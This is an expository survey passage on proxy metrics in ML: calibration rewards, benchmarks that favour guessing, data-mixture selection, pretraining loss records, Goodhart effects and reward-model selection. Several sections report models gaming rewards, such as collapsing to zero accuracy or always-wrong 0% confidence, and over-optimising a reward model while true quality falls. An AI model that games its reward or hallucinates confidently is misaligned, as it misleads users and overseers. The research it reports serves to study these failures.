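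Calibration error is therefore a dangerous criterion for choosing between these models. Over all questions, it ranks the five in reverse order of accuracy, as does the average Brier score. Selecting by the combined reward, which is accuracy minus the Brier score, puts the second model first.

#### Why a log score can collapse

With honest confidence, the expected value of correctness plus the log score is $p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$. Its slope is

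$$1+\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which falls without limit as $p$ approaches zero. A larger reward for correctness replaces the 1 with a bigger number, but there will still be questions hard enough for the slope to be negative, where improving the answer lowers the reward. For the combined Brier reward the slope is $2p$, which is never negative.

Whether a model collapses in practice seems to depend on how often it is below the 65% mark. Compared with correctness-only training, adding the log score lowered Qwen 2.5's accuracy a little on BigMath, from 67.4% to 63.4%, and on the original HotpotQA, from 65.7% to 64.7%. On DeepMath, a harder set of mathematics problems, it lowered accuracy from 42.4% to 0.0%. A partial collapse can be hard to see in an average. On BigMath, accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points on easy problems and by about 5 on hard ones.

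Developers can still use a log score if they give it a small weight and limit how extreme the stated confidence can be. With a weight of about 0.19, a higher chance of being right lowers the expected reward only when that chance is below 0.5%, the lowest confidence the scale allows. With these settings, accuracy on the modified HotpotQA was 41.9%, almost the same as when rewarding correctness alone.

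#### Safe rewards can still weaken learning

A reward that never favours giving up may still do little to encourage a model to try. Tan and colleagues tested a hybrid that gives $q$ for a correct answer and $q+\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. In theory it always favours the best possible answer, but models trained with it reached only 26.4% accuracy on DeepMath, compared with 40.6% for the combined Brier reward.

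A plausible reason is that the hybrid gives little extra reward for progress on hard questions. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the expected reward under correctness alone, 0.03 under the combined reward and 0.016 under the hybrid. The weighted loss in the X-ray study may have slowed learning for a similar reason, although neither set of experiments isolates this cause.

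### Benchmarks that favour guessing

Right-or-wrong scoring also affects which finished models developers prefer. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that most benchmarks favour models that guess, and that this helps explain why hallucinations (plausible but false statements) persist. They first made the argument in 2025, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* presented it to a wider audience.

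If a benchmark gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or none, declining to answer is never the best choice. Whatever the model believes, at least one possible answer has some chance of being correct, so giving that answer has an expected score above 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations from influential leaderboards and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses language models as judges, and its instructions could still lead them to score "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors.

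Two OpenAI models show how this affects model selection. Both answered SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Correct minus wrong | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Correct when told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 20.2% |

A developer who selects by accuracy would choose o4-mini over GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini makes nearly four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate when both models were told to guess, so o4-mini's lead came from guessing more often.

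#### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the evaluator will score errors, an approach they call "open rubrics". If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $L$ points, and declining scores 0, then answering with probability $p$ of being correct raises the expected score when $p-(1-p)L>0$, or $p>L/(1+L)$. This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point and 75% for a penalty of 3.

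Tan and colleagues show that rewards like the combined reward are equivalent to averaging over many such tests with different thresholds $t$, where the model answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds $t$. Giving each threshold a weight of $2(1-t)$ yields exactly the combined Brier reward. The model therefore states one confidence instead of deciding separately, for every possible penalty, whether to answer.

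To test open rubrics, Kalai and colleagues applied a simple method for reducing hallucinations to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and declined to answer if its two answers disagreed. On ordinary SimpleQA, the method reduced errors but lowered all four models' accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, so ranking models by accuracy would discourage its use. With a stated penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the method raised every model's score.

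The method also helped when the rubric stated no penalty, but that result is not evidence for the original method, because the researchers had changed it to pick the better of the two answers instead of declining. An unstated penalty of 1 was also enough to make the method look worthwhile for all four models. The open rubric gives the model a chance to adapt, and the models did decline more often when the stated penalty was higher, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by never answering.

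#### Objections and limits

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) cites a rival view that hallucination is unavoidable because no model of finite size can approximate every computable function, so some inputs will always produce errors. This does not refute Kalai and colleagues, because a model that lacks an answer can decline to give one. Better scoring can make a model decline more often, but it can't supply the missing knowledge. Better scoring also doesn't help if a model has memorised the test questions, a problem the 2026 paper emphasises.

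Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a penalty when they ask a question. A model might therefore do well on open rubrics and still misestimate the harm an error would do in ordinary use. Their scheme also classes every response as correct, wrong or a refusal, with no category for a hedged answer such as "probably 1912".

The proof shows that scoring models on accuracy rewards guessing, and the training experiments show that small models respond to such rewards. Neither shows how much of the hallucination in widely used models comes from developers' pursuit of benchmark scores.

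#### Changes to benchmarks

Some evaluations now report more than accuracy, though not necessarily because of this argument. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. A model maximises this score by answering only when it is more than 50% confident, a threshold that Kalai and colleagues consider better than zero but not right for every use.

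Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, uses accuracy as its main score but also reports calibration error. Kalai and colleagues object that calibration error does not measure hallucination, since a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. Tan and colleagues' models learned almost exactly that behaviour when rewarded for the Brier score alone.

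AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures hallucination rate as well as accuracy. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record of 57% on the benchmark in April 2026, but when it didn't know an answer, it gave a confident wrong one nearly nine times out of ten.

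## Choosing pretraining data by a weighted validation loss

Before developers reward a language model for correct answers, they pretrain it on a very large body of text. They have to decide how much of that text should come from each of several domains, such as web pages, code and mathematics. The training budget is limited, so including more code leaves less room for other text.

*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one optimisation problem inside another. For any set of shares, training finds the parameters with the lowest loss on that mixture. The developer wants the shares that produce the model with the lowest loss on validation text. Solving this directly would take far too much compute, because every candidate mixture would need a full training run.

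The alternative that needs the least compute is a fixed rule, such as giving every domain an equal share or a share in proportion to its available text. Temperature sampling lies between the two. It raises each domain's share of the available text to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a collection is 90% web pages and 10% code, $T=2$ gives shares of 75% and 25%.

### Predicting losses from small runs

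A more elaborate method searches for a good mixture by training many small models, each on different shares of the domains. The developer measures each model's loss on validation text from every domain, where the loss is the average log loss for predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The developer then fits a function that predicts these losses from the shares, finds the shares that minimise a weighted sum of the predicted losses, and trains the large model on that mixture.

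Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models*, list several functions that researchers have fitted. One of them predicts the loss on domain $j$ as

$$L_j(p)=c_j+b_j\exp\Big(\sum_i A_{ij}\,p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of domain $i$, and $c_j$, $b_j$ and $A_{ij}$ come from the small runs. The developer then minimises $\sum_j h_j L_j(p)$, where $h_j$ is the weight on domain $j$.

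As an invented example, suppose each domain's loss depends only on its own share $p_j$ and equals $c_j+e^{-5p_j}$, where $c_j$ is 2.0 for general text, 0.8 for code and 1.2 for mathematics. The table lists the domains in the same order.

| Weights in the validation loss | Chosen shares | General loss | Code loss | Mathematics loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33%, 33%, 33% | 2.19 | 0.99 | 1.39 |
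| 20%, 60%, 20% | 26%, 48%, 26% | 2.27 | 0.89 | 1.47 |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 19%, 61%, 19% | 2.38 | 0.85 | 1.58 |
| 0%, 50%, 50% | 0%, 50%, 50% | 3.00 | 0.88 | 1.28 |

Raising the weight on code from 60% to 80% lowers the code loss by only 0.04 and raises each of the other losses by 0.11. In the last row, the developer leaves general text out of the validation loss, and the best mixture contains none of it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers this kind of case because all the domains share one budget.

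With real data, training on one domain also lowers the loss on others. Suppose code lowered the mathematics loss at two-fifths of the rate that mathematical text does. With equal weights, the best mixture would then be 36% general text, 46% code and 18% mathematics. The mathematics loss would be 1.36, lower than before, although the model would train on about half as much mathematics. Two of the functions that Liu and colleagues list, BiMix and AutoScale, cannot capture effects between domains because they predict each domain's loss from its own share alone.

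### Whether a lower loss means better task scores

Developers mostly care about how well a model does tasks, and they use validation loss as a less noisy proxy. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2025 by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss, which made the results noisier. They considered loss on one fixed dataset unsuitable because their models had trained on different data, and a model trained on text resembling the validation set can have a low loss there without being more capable in general.

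The evidence that optimised mixtures improve task scores is inconsistent. Chen and colleagues report that learned mixtures often give better models than simple rules for the same budget. But they also describe equal and proportional shares as strong baselines, which behave predictably across settings and need almost no extra compute. A small gain from a learned mixture may not justify the dozens of extra training runs needed to find it.

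The gain over random selection can be small. In *CLIVO*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared methods for choosing 100,000 examples from a pool of 8 million for a later stage of training, in which a 7-billion-parameter model learned to follow instructions about images and text. RegMix, which predicts loss from the share of data from each source, averaged 67.21 across four targets, against 66.99 for random selection.

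| Method | General vision | Documents and charts | Knowledge | All seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 63.57 | 77.73 | 60.05 | 66.61 |
| RegMix (predicts loss) | 62.91 | 79.12 | 59.80 | 67.00 |
| CLIMB (predicts task scores) | 65.44 | 77.80 | 61.40 | 67.53 |
| CLIVO (learns the validation loss) | 67.28 | 79.64 | 61.76 | 68.13 |
| All 8 million examples | 69.23 | 80.87 | 63.81 | 71.01 |

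RegMix did better than random selection on documents and charts but slightly worse on general vision and knowledge. Its average hides these differences.

#### Learning the weights from task scores

Wang and colleagues propose CLIVO, a method that replaces hand-set validation weights with learned ones. They sorted the pool into 100 clusters of similar examples, trained 128 models on different mixtures of these clusters and scored each model on the actual tests. They then looked for validation examples on which models with lower loss had higher test scores. From 10,000 candidates, they kept 64 for each target and fitted a nonnegative weight to each example so that the weighted loss tracked the test scores.

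To search for the best mixture, they trained an "expert" model on each cluster and averaged the experts' parameters, weighting each expert by its cluster's share of the mixture. This gives an approximate model for any mixture without further training. The search adjusts all 100 shares together to lower the learned loss.

The resulting mixtures scored 69.20 on average, 2.2 points above random selection, while RegMix gained only 0.2. The comparison with RegMix does not isolate the effect of the learned weights, because RegMix also divided the data by source instead of by cluster and searched in a different way. CLIMB, which also used clusters and predicted task scores directly, averaged 68.04.

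Learned weights can also fit noise. With 128 models, the correlation between an irrelevant example's loss and the test scores has a standard error of about 0.09, so among 10,000 such examples a few would exceed 0.3 by chance. Wang and colleagues' final scores come from newly trained models, which guards against a gain only in the fitted loss. But the method tunes the data towards the same targets reported in the table, and abilities outside those targets could still get worse.

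### Separating the amount of data from its weight

Changing a domain's share changes both how much of that text the model trains on and how strongly errors on that text influence the parameters. Li, Zhang and colleagues separated these effects in *Beyond Data Schedule* (October 2026). They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 26.25 billion tokens of knowledge text and 3.75 billion tokens of mathematics, a ratio of 7 to 1, and varied only the order of the text and the weight on each domain's loss. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

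| Training | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge first, then mathematics | 29.45 | 36.62 |
| Mathematics first, then knowledge | 31.78 | 0.76 |
| Mixed throughout, equal loss weights | 31.40 | 27.67 |
| Mixed throughout, mathematics loss doubled | 32.27 | 38.59 |
| Mixed throughout, automatic weights | 32.24 | 39.80 |

The models trained on one domain after the other lost some of what they had learned first. Mixing the domains prevented the worst of this forgetting, and doubling the weight on mathematics then improved both scores. With the doubled weight, mathematics has about the same average influence on the parameters as it would in a 7-to-2 mixture, but the model still trains on as much knowledge text as before.

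Doubling the weight on mathematics in a 3-to-1 mixture also raised both scores, so the original mixtures were not on the Pareto front. Larger weights kept raising the mathematics score but eventually lowered the knowledge score, which is the usual trade-off.

Li and colleagues attribute the joint gain to learning rates. With the simplest training algorithm, doubling a domain's loss weight is the same as doubling its learning rate. If two domains learn best at different rates, a single shared rate is a compromise, and changing the mixture does not remove it. For the simple case of linear regression on two domains that use separate features, they prove that every mixture with a shared rate has a higher loss on at least one domain than the best separate rates achieve.

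The mathematics gain of 10.9 points is large. The knowledge gain of 0.87 points is less certain, because each result comes from a single run and the doubled weight had the highest MMLU score of the five weights tested. With about 14,000 questions in MMLU, the choice of questions alone gives a difference like this a standard error of about half a point. All the models were also weak on MMLU, where guessing among the four options scores 25.

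The automatic weights, set by a method called LARE, provide some further support. LARE makes each domain's weight inversely proportional to the square root of its current loss, so a domain with a quarter of the loss gets twice the weight. The weather model AIFS also gives larger weights to quantities with small losses. In a run eight times as long that also included code, LARE raised MMLU by 0.83 points, GSM8K by 17.06 and a harder mathematics test by 9.00, and improved both coding tests. The gains in knowledge are small but positive in each of these comparisons.

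### How far small runs predict large ones

The small-run method works only if the best mixtures for small models are also best, or nearly best, for the large one. Chen and colleagues list poor transfer between models, domains, objectives and validation sets among the main open problems.

The best mixture can change with the amount of data even if the fitted function is exactly right. In AutoScale's function, the part of a domain's loss that more data can remove falls as a power of the amount of text from that domain. Suppose this part is $N^{-0.2}$ for general text and $N^{-0.5}$ for code, where $N$ is the amount of text in some unit, and both losses have equal weight.

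| Total training text | Best share of code | Sum of losses with 58% code | Sum of losses with 33% code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 58% | 1.17 | 1.23 |
| 1,000 units | 33% | 0.340 | 0.327 |

Code helps more at first because its loss falls quickly, but for the same reason the large run soon has enough of it. A developer who copied the small run's mixture would use far too much code, since the mixture that is better for the small run is worse for the large one. In this example, the mistake raises the loss by only 4% of the removable loss. Functions that include the amount of data can correct for this, but only by extrapolating well beyond the runs used to fit them. A sensible check is to repeat the search at two or three sizes and see whether the best shares change with size.

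### A loss measured on OpenAI's own code

Developers also use validation loss to track progress between generations of models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record in November of the average loss described earlier, which the post calls log-perplexity, and argued that developers should adopt it to compare models and inform shared safety standards. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) stresses that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, but finds it striking how well the two still correlate.

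*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the token that came next.

The evaluation organisation METR fitted two straight lines to the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). In this fit, the loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years.

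The steep line covers less than a year of releases, and the cause of the change is uncertain. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements together. Because METR plotted the models by release date, releasing the improvements together could make steady research appear as a sudden drop.

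Part of the bend might also come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that the record may not correct for a change, starting with GPT-4o, in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. If a passage has a total loss of 90, the average is 0.90 over 100 tokens but 1.00 over 90 tokens. A switch to longer tokens would therefore hide some of the progress after GPT-4 and make the later fall look more abrupt. OpenAI also acknowledges that the set of held-out code is small.

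#### What the record can show

OpenAI's figures are good evidence that its newer base models predict its code better than the older ones did, but they can't be compared directly with other companies' figures. Anthropic published its own curve in December. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

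A lower loss on code also doesn't necessarily mean a better model overall. In the invented table, shifting the mixture towards code cut the code loss from 0.99 to 0.85 but made the other two losses worse. An outsider who saw only the code loss would think the model had improved. Critics have made a similar point about OpenAI's record, because recent models train more heavily on code.

Data on other models suggest that this may matter less than it seems. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the losses of 19 open-weight models on code, web text and a miscellaneous set, all written after the models' training cutoffs. The three losses correlated strongly, and the main result was much the same whichever loss was used. But these models came from several developers, and the finding may not hold for OpenAI's.

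The largest gap in the record is what happens after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply, calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives these examples, in which a higher capability score is better.

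| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Anyone who chose among these four by pretraining loss would pick GPT-4.5, which scores 12 points below o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Differences in later training are less of a problem when choosing a data mixture, since developers can train every candidate the same way afterwards. Even then, the mixture with the lowest loss may not gain the most from that training.

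Ivanov estimated the size of the effect by using the models' loss and release date to predict their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half as fast as the best models with public weights were improving overall.

These gains matter for Pachocki's further proposal that companies agree on limits based partly on loss and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. If Ivanov's estimate held for the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the pace of progress. Kaplan warns in reply that companies could change the measured loss through their training set-up or the format of the test, and that a cap would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

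## Ranking candidate models by a stand-in score

Pretraining loss, validation loss and benchmark accuracy all stand in for a model's true quality, and each is that quality plus some error. Choosing the candidate with the best score therefore selects for favorable errors as well as quality, which is the "regressional" form of Goodhart's law. How much the choice improves true quality depends on how the errors are distributed, especially how often very large ones occur.

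Let $G$ be a candidate's quality, $\xi$ the error and $M=G+\xi$ the score, all measured from their averages. If quality and error are independent and normal, the expected quality of a candidate with score $s$ is

$$E(G\mid M=s)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}\,s.$$

When quality and noise have equal variances, a candidate's expected quality is half its score, with both measured from the average. A candidate that scores 3 above average has an expected quality of 1.5, and the rest of its score is, on average, luck. Searching more candidates still raises the expected quality of the top scorer. If both standard deviations are 1, that expected quality is 1.09 with 10 candidates and 2.29 with 1,000.

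That changes if large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. In the table, quality is normally distributed, both standard deviations are 1, and only the shape of the error distribution varies. The exponential case uses a Laplace distribution, and the power-law case uses a rescaled t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Score | Expected quality, normal error | Exponential tails | Power-law tails |
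|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.34 | 1.51 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.41 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.41 | 0.42 |

The three columns are similar up to a score of 3. Above that, quality barely rises with the score under exponential tails, and it falls under power-law tails. Under power-law tails, a score of 10 almost always comes from a huge error, so it is weak evidence of the candidate's quality. A developer who had seen only candidates with ordinary scores would have little warning of this.

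### Weak and strong Goodhart effects

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak if pushing the score higher doesn't help the goal, and strong if it harms the goal. They measure this by the correlation between score and quality among the top scorers, which is near zero in the weak case and negative in the strong one. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, define the outcomes mainly by how expected quality changes as the required score rises.

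| Outcome | Expected quality as the required score rises | Conditions that lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Approaches its maximum, and the score stays informative among top scorers | Independent error with a lighter tail than quality |
| Benign | Approaches its maximum, but the correlation among top scorers fades to zero | Quality and error both normal, with quality varying more |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of the maximum | Light-tailed quality and an independent, heavy-tailed error |
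| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Light-tailed quality and a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where quality is lowest |

The two papers can classify the same case differently. In the power-law column above, quality falls as the score rises, so the effect is strong by the 2024 definition. It is weak by the 2025 definition because quality falls only to the average.

The benign case holds even if quality and error are correlated. With normal variables, the formula for expected quality becomes $s(a+c)/(a+b+2c)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the variances of quality and error and $c$ is their covariance. Since $a+c$ is the covariance between quality and score, harder selection lowers expected quality only if score and quality were already negatively correlated among ordinary candidates, which a correlation check would reveal. With heavy tails, the same check can show a positive correlation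 even when the top scorers are poor.

The conditions for the strong effect come from one constructed example, so they show that it can happen but not how often. In that example, expected quality is proportional to $1/m^{\,b-1}$, where $m$ is the required score and a larger $b$ here means that the error has a lighter tail. Doubling the required score cuts expected quality to a quarter at $b=3$ and to a sixteenth at $b=5$. A lighter tail makes expected quality fall faster here, the reverse of the usual pattern, because of how the error depends on quality.

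When errors have thick tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rough limit, keeping at least a share $\sqrt{1/\rho^2-1}$ of the candidates, where $\rho$ is the overall correlation between score and quality. That share is about half at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. Safely keeping only the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. Few validation scores are nearly that accurate, but many searches keep far less than 1% of candidates, so developers rely on their errors having thin tails, usually without checking.

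*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can know in advance at what point optimisation will turn harmful, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on optimisation. The argument is weaker for everyday model selection, where developers can often test the top few candidates on a better measure before using any of them.

### A search over network settings

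A score can also predict something real about a model and still be useless for choosing one. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, found this among networks with different hyperparameters, the settings developers fix before training. In each of 20 or 30 rounds per task, they trained 48 new small networks, varying the learning rate, width, depth and amount of regularisation, and compared rules for picking one.

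The tasks were to predict how easily a compound passes through a layer of intestinal cells, how readily it dissolves in fat, how well variants of two kinds of protein work, and how cancer cells respond to drugs absent from training. In most tasks, the deployment data differed from the training data by design. To measure how well validation rankings transferred to deployment, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between validation loss and deployment loss across the 48 networks.

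The main alternative to validation loss was an activity score, the average squared output of a network's hidden units on training data. The score takes little compute, and theory links it to the curvature of the loss. It also predicted the generalisation gap (deployment loss minus training loss) on the compound tasks, with a correlation between 0.16 and 0.35 after controlling for network size and learning rate.

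The table gives the median deployment loss of the network that each rule picked, where lower is better. It leaves out networks in which most hidden units had stopped responding to any input.

| Task | Rank correlation | Lowest validation loss | Lowest activity | Both ranks added | Random pick | Best of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility in fat, new structures | 0.72 | 0.495 | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.535 | 0.477 |
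| Drug response, new drugs | 0.19 | 0.709 | 0.726 | 0.712 | 0.730 | 0.667 |
| Amylase, an enzyme | 0.01 | 2.58 | 2.12 | 2.34 | 2.51 | 1.47 |
| Hydrophobic core of a protein | −0.10 | 22.9 | 22.8 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 20.6 |

The planned analysis covered four tasks, including three of these, and the activity score alone was not significantly better than validation loss on any of them. Adding its ranks to the validation ranks significantly improved results for solubility but significantly worsened them for the hydrophobic core, where validation rankings transferred worst and a second score was most needed. Every pool contained better networks than the ones selected.

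Part of the explanation is that deployment loss equals training loss plus the gap between the two. A network with a training loss of 0.10 and a gap of 0.30 has a deployment loss of 0.40, while one with a training loss of 0.35 and a gap of 0.10 has a deployment loss of 0.45. Ranking these networks by gap would put the second one first despite its higher deployment loss, even if the gap were measured perfectly.

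#### Networks that had learned nothing

On amylase, most of the activity score's advantage over validation loss came from picking networks whose hidden units were almost all dead. With these networks included, the score beat validation loss in all 20 rounds and lowered the median deployment loss by 1.39. Typically, 99.8% of the hidden units in the networks it picked were dead, and in 14 rounds the chosen network gave exactly the same prediction for every variant. Predicting the training average happens to give a low squared error on this task, but it does not distinguish good enzymes from bad ones. After the researchers removed the mostly dead networks, the advantage shrank to 0.36 and was no longer significant.

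The researchers set the rule for removing networks after seeing this result, which would normally be suspicious. But the dead units and constant predictions leave little doubt that the removed networks had learned nothing. Any score that rewards low activity or low complexity can favour such networks.

#### A longer search

Extending the search from 8 to 48 trials improved deployment loss where validation rankings carried over to deployment, but not on the hydrophobic core. Under the normal model, with the rank correlation treated as an ordinary one, moving from the best of 8 to the best of 48 raises expected quality by about 0.6 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.72 and lowers it by 0.08 at −0.10. A more sophisticated search didn't help on the hydrophobic core either. After 48 trials, using earlier validation results to choose the next settings gave a median loss of 23.29, against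 22.79 for random settings, though with only ten runs of each the difference may be chance.

On that task, every protein variant in deployment was fitter than any in training, and the validation data came from the same fitness range as the training data. The networks that extrapolated best typically had twice the learning rate and four times the width of those selected by validation score. More validation data from the same range would not have revealed this difference.

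Selection by validation ranking fails when the deployment data change which model is best, and harder examples alone do not necessarily do that. In one check on the drug data, Nagarsekar and colleagues moved the examples that all networks found hard into the deployment set, expecting to break the validation ranking. The rank correlation instead rose from 0.19 to 0.83 in one run and 0.71 in another, because the hard examples raised every network's loss by a similar amount.

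These were plain networks with fixed input features, and some performed well below the best published results, so the findings may not carry over to large pretrained models. The activity score may also be useful in combination with training loss when there is no validation set. Adding it gave a lower median deployment loss on all four tasks tried, but the researchers did not test whether the differences were significant.

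### Reward models and ranked pairs

Developers of language models face a similar selection problem with reward models. A program can reward correct answers in mathematics but can't judge an essay or advice, so developers train a second network, the reward model, on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. The reward model's scores then serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on ranked pairs, which is how often it gives the preferred answer the higher score.

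In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published curves of reward over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality levels off and then falls. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, attributes the fall partly to the language model giving answers, as training proceeds, that were rare or absent among the pairs used to train the reward model. Accuracy on held-out pairs then doesn't measure how well the reward model judges these new answers. Later research has given several more reasons why that accuracy is a poor guide.

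#### Choosing the best of several samples

Pair accuracy does work for one purpose, best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one, with no further training. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which ask the reward model to pick the one correct answer out of four. They then had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question from seven other tests. Benchmark scores correlated with the quality of the chosen answers at 0.87.

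The benchmark was much less useful for training. Malik and colleagues trained a language model with each of 17 reward models. Very low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced language models that performed similarly. Some top-scoring reward models did badly, mostly when they had started from a different base model than the language model or had learned from different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own language model instead of using the finished reward model.

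Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores and leaves the language model unchanged. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling. Training the language model on the scores also depends on how far apart they are.

### Why a less accurate reward model can teach better

Suppose a language model gives three possible answers with equal probability, and developers can train it with either of two reward models.

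| Answer | True quality | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Good | 1 | 0.51 | 0.9 |

A ranks all three pairs correctly, while B gets one wrong. Reinforcement learning raises or lowers an answer's logit, the number that determines its probability, at a rate of

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward. A's rewards are all within 0.01 of their average, so training barely moves. At the start, average true quality rises 45 times as fast under B, which quickly teaches the language model to avoid the poor answer.

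B is the worse choice for a long run. Once the poor answer has become rare, training with B slowly replaces the good answer with the fair one. True quality rises from 0.5 and later falls back towards 0.5, even though B's reward rises throughout. With A, true quality would eventually approach 1.

Multiplying A's scores by 50 would solve the problem in this example. Rescaling helps less if a reward model gives clearly different scores to answers that the language model almost never gives, but nearly equal scores to the likely ones. Razin and colleagues therefore measure reward variance, the variance of the scores over the answers that a particular language model gives. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold, however accurate the reward model is.

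They tested the theory on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong existing reward model as the "true" reward. One reward model was perfectly accurate by construction, but its scores were squeezed together, with a variance of 0.11. The others ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers correctly, with variances between 0.31 and 0.63. Training on the perfectly accurate model raised true reward much more slowly than training on the others. During the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the inaccurate models raised true reward more than training on the true reward itself. In longer runs, true reward levelled off sooner under inaccurate reward models and sometimes fell.

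After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation may not hold generally, because there were only a few reward models and the researchers had deliberately flattened the most accurate one. Variance is also unreliable as the only criterion. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate and true reward did not rise as much. The best reward model also differed between language models, so no single ranking can be right for all of them.

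#### Errors that help

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some wrong rewards speed up learning. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 but is rare, a mediocre answer has 0.8 and is common, and everything else has −1. Because an answer's logit moves in proportion to its probability, the mediocre answer gains probability first. Training then stalls for a long time, since the average reward is already close to 0.8. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 avoids the stall. Other errors, such as a wrong score for an answer the language model almost never gives, hardly matter.

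Pair accuracy counts all these errors equally. Shang and colleagues adjusted it so that a wrong ranking doesn't count as an error if the rejected answers still score below the language model's average reward. Across 13 reward models and four language models, the adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Researchers have not yet turned the theory of which errors matter into a reliable way to choose a reward model.

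### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

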